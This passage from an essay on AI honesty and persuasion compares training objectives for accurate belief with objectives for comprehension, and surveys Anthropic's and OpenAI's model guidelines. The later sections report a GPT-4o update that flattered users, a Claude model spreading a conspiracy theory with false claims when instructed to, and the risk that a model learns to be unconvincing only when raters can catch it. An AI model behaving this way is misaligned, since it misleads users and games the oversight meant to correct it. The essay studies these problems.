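score = 1 − (c − e)²

where c is how likely the listener thinks a claim is after the conversation, and e is how likely the evidence makes it. For the claim that antibiotics cure colds, e is close to 0, so Nina's 80% scores 0.36, and a drop to 10% would raise the score to 0.99. If the evidence made it 50% likely that zinc helps and she were 90% sure, the score would be 0.84, and the model could improve it only by making her less confident. It would therefore have reason to tell people they are wrong, to say which account is true and to convey how sure to be.

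This objective has problems too. Nina could score 0.99 without being able to explain anything, by trusting the model's summary of the evidence, as Pritchard's learner did with the tides. Somebody also has to supply e. Doctors agree about colds, but economists disagree about how many jobs a minimum wage eliminates, and no amount of evidence settles whether abortion is wrong. Even on a factual question, reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, as Anna and Ben did about their tap water.

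None of the candidate sources for e is satisfactory. Experts, the obvious choice, can be confidently wrong, as chemists were about the inert gases. Events settle some questions, such as who wins an election, but only later. Letting a developer decide would give one company a great deal of influence over what people believe.

OpenAI has expressed a similar worry about values. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models used the company's own view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave. A survey can help a company choose defaults, but it can't establish facts such as how many jobs are lost because of a minimum wage.

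A reasonable compromise would be to train for accurate belief on questions with an agreed answer and for comprehension on the rest. People would still dispute which questions are settled, and creationists would object to counting evolution among them. But the developer would have to take sides on far fewer questions.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Neither company asks for a comprehension-only model. Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). In it, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be honest about things people may not want to hear, to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to volunteer information that a user would want. Claude would therefore tell Nina that the tablets won't help, and probably say something about her rash. Claude may also appeal to emotions or self-interest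 if the appeal is accurate and relevant, so it could still motivate a tuberculosis patient.

Other parts of the constitution are closer to a comprehension objective. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people, and generally not to volunteer political opinions. Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, since the user can always ask. They advise more care with alternative medicine, where a wrong belief can do harm, so Claude might treat a question about homeopathy differently from one about tarot.

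They also separate sincere assertions, which Claude makes in its own name, from performative ones, which both Claude and the user know are not Claude's own views. A persuasive essay a user requests is performative, so Claude may write it without lying.

OpenAI began much closer to the comprehension-only model. The first version of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, came out in May 2024 and included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". By February 2025 the Spec had a section called "Seek the truth together", which OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes as helping users make their own best decisions without steering them towards an agenda. That version also included an instruction to correct mistaken statements politely, according to 24 Канал's *ChatGPT станет другим*.

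The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's model guidelines keeps objectivity as a firm default. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users can ask for a slanted view, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should give him both supporters' and critics' views. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* adds that models should be open about what they know and don't know.

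The new Model Spec allows a model to raise consequences a user may have overlooked. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes a passage about someone who may regret sending an angry email. The model can help him reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what he would eventually decide as a decision he has made. Under this rule, Nina would get a warning and then make up her own mind.

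Both companies thus ask for accurate beliefs on factual matters and restraint on disputed ones. But these documents describe conduct, which developers still have to turn into something they can reward. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between what developers promise and how their models behave, citing as an example an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively.

The conspiracy experiments show another gap. Askell and Carlsmith rule out instructions to give users false information that could deceive them. Yet Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released after publishing the constitution, promoted the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations in which researchers told it to, and about 41% of its claims were false. Under the same instructions, the figure for GPT-5.2 was under 4%. Both companies have released newer models since.

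### Good at truth, bad at error

One proposal from 2026 addresses the worry that even a well-meaning AI could be so persuasive that its mistakes convince everyone. The danger is greatest in moral philosophy, where people have no clear way to check an answer. If developers train a model on philosophers' ratings of its arguments, it learns to produce arguments that philosophers find convincing, whether or not they are correct. Asking for formal proofs would help with only some questions. The proposal is therefore to make AI that is unusually good at being right but unusually bad at persuading people of errors.

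In a rough version of the proposal, people rate the model's arguments, and developers reverse the sign of the rating whenever an argument is provably wrong. A flawed argument that raters score at 0.8 gets −0.8, while one that convinces almost nobody might get −0.1, so when the model is wrong it does best by being unconvincing. The proposal's originator doubts that this exact method would work.

GPT-4o partly achieved this result without special training. When given a single instruction to be accurate, it was less than half as effective at promoting conspiracy theories as at correcting them. But a fact-checker could look up most of those claims. Few philosophical errors can be proven, so training on checkable mistakes would have to make a model unconvincing about uncheckable ones too. The model might instead learn to be unconvincing only when raters could catch its mistakes.

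The proposal also conflicts with what the comprehension-only model does best. A model that learned to argue badly for anything false might also explain homeopathy or Ptolemy's theory of the planets badly. Askell and Carlsmith's distinction between sincere and performative assertions suggests a way to avoid this. Developers could apply the penalty only when the model argues in its own name, not when a student asks what Ptolemy thought.
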